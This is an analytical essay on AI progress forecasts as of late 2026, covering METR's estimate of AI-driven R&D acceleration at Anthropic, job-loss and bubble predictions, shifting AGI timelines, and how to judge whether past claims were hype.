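OpenAI's ten-year claim is more likely to come true if AI helps build its successors. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks and interview about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

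If that pace continued, the six and a half years left before OpenAI's deadline of May 2033 would bring as much progress as 13 years at the old rate. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR is fairly credible here because it takes no payment for such work and many of its staff had not expected the result. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

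METR also ran a small randomised experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with an older model, Opus 4.6. This is direct evidence that newer models help researchers more. But running time is easy to measure, so the experiment does not show how much the models help someone choose what to research.

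In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Either the situation changed within weeks or Google's index of overall capability did not capture something its managers could see.

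In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, with people still choosing the priorities and judging the results. This target is much easier to check than OpenAI's 2023 statements about superintelligence.

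### Jobs and the bubble

Goldman Sachs's economists described an illustrative scenario for the United States in which AI eventually replaced 7% of workers, or about 11 million people, but they never forecast 300 million job losses. *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, which is less than 2% of the 11 million in the scenario. The same analysis put construction jobs tied to data centres at 319,000 above their usual trend.

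Layoffs are an imperfect measure, because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or stop hiring instead of laying people off. HRD America reported that American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but that hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000 from the month before. AI may be part of the reason, but unemployment has not risen on the scale that the headlines of 2023 suggested.

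titotal's forecast of a boom came true. A reader who returned to Leong's post in November 2025 thought it was too early to judge whether there was a bubble, but that the forecast looked good. The leading companies have since grown faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, rose 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 it covers. Customers are therefore spending much more on AI than in 2023, but investors could still be paying too much for the companies, as they did in 1999 for internet companies that had real customers.

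In December 2025 MIT Technology Review argued in *The great AI hype correction of 2025* that the leaders of AI companies had promised more than they could deliver and that people should reset their expectations. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users that summer, and many businesses had gained little from their AI projects. The advice was sound for a manager about to replace staff with a chatbot, but it was a poor guide to the following year, because METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from about October 2025, two months before the article appeared.

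### Who expects what now

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast the most. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its progress in mathematics.

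The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. But he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Four years earlier, the superforecasters had given a 1% chance of AGI by 2030. Erdil now sounds cautious, even though his estimate is about twenty times as high and is for a more demanding outcome with an earlier deadline.

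Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, extended a trend in Anthropic's data and concluded that AI could plausibly do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quoted this extrapolation and found METR's report grim but unsurprising. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. Naam drew nearly the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data and blamed Anthropic for withholding evidence that might settle the question.

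These people mostly agree on what the models can do today but disagree about whether skill at tasks that a computer can check will carry over to choosing a research direction or running a business. If it does, Patel's dates are reasonable, because the same training methods will keep working. Otherwise, companies will have to find another way to teach judgement, and nobody knows how long that would take. The weak results on METR's new tasks support Erdil's view for now, but they cover only current models, and weaknesses that critics found in GPT-4 often disappeared within two years.

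Some sceptics rely on history instead. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer compares expectations of AI with religious prophecies and with the inflated hopes for the Human Genome Project, and argues that the best bet is always that "tomorrow will be more or less like today". The failed prophecies are a good reason to demand strong evidence. But tomorrow can be more or less like today even when change is very fast. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every 135 days, it grows by about 0.5% a day and is 6.5 times as long after a year.

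### Being right and having had grounds

A claim can be hype when somebody makes it and still come true. Suppose ten people each say that a different event is certain, when the available evidence gives each event a 30% chance. About three of them will be right, but none had grounds for certainty. Whether a claim was hype depends on how its confidence compares with the evidence the speaker had at the time, including private evidence. When Altman posted about AGI in December 2022, for example, he had access to GPT-4 and his readers did not.

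In May 2023 OpenAI called it "conceivable" that AI would surpass experts generally within ten years. The claim has held up well so far. AI has already done mathematics that the best specialists had tried and failed to do, and respected observers expect it to surpass experts generally before the ten years are over. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4's results and a formula for how well larger models would predict text, though not for what else they could do. That was enough to justify "conceivable", so the claim as worded was not hype, although OpenAI should have given its reasons. The headline that people had ten years to prepare was hype, even if such an AI arrives in that time, because nothing OpenAI had published supported a deadline.

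The bubble forecast has proved less accurate, though titotal had decent reasons for it. Deep learning's great successes had depended on enormous datasets, and self-driving cars had shown that it spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous. titotal expected the boom to end when people noticed these limits. But models then learned to prove theorems and write software by practising on problems with checkable answers, which requires far fewer human examples, and driverless taxis spread to several American cities. The remaining limit depends more on whether answers are easy to check than on how much data exists.

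titotal also wrote flatly that there "will be no AGI in the next 10 years", without giving a probability. The evidence of March 2023 justified doubt about the Metaculus dates, but it could not justify certainty that they were wrong. Even if 2033 comes without AGI, titotal will have been right with more confidence than anyone had grounds for.
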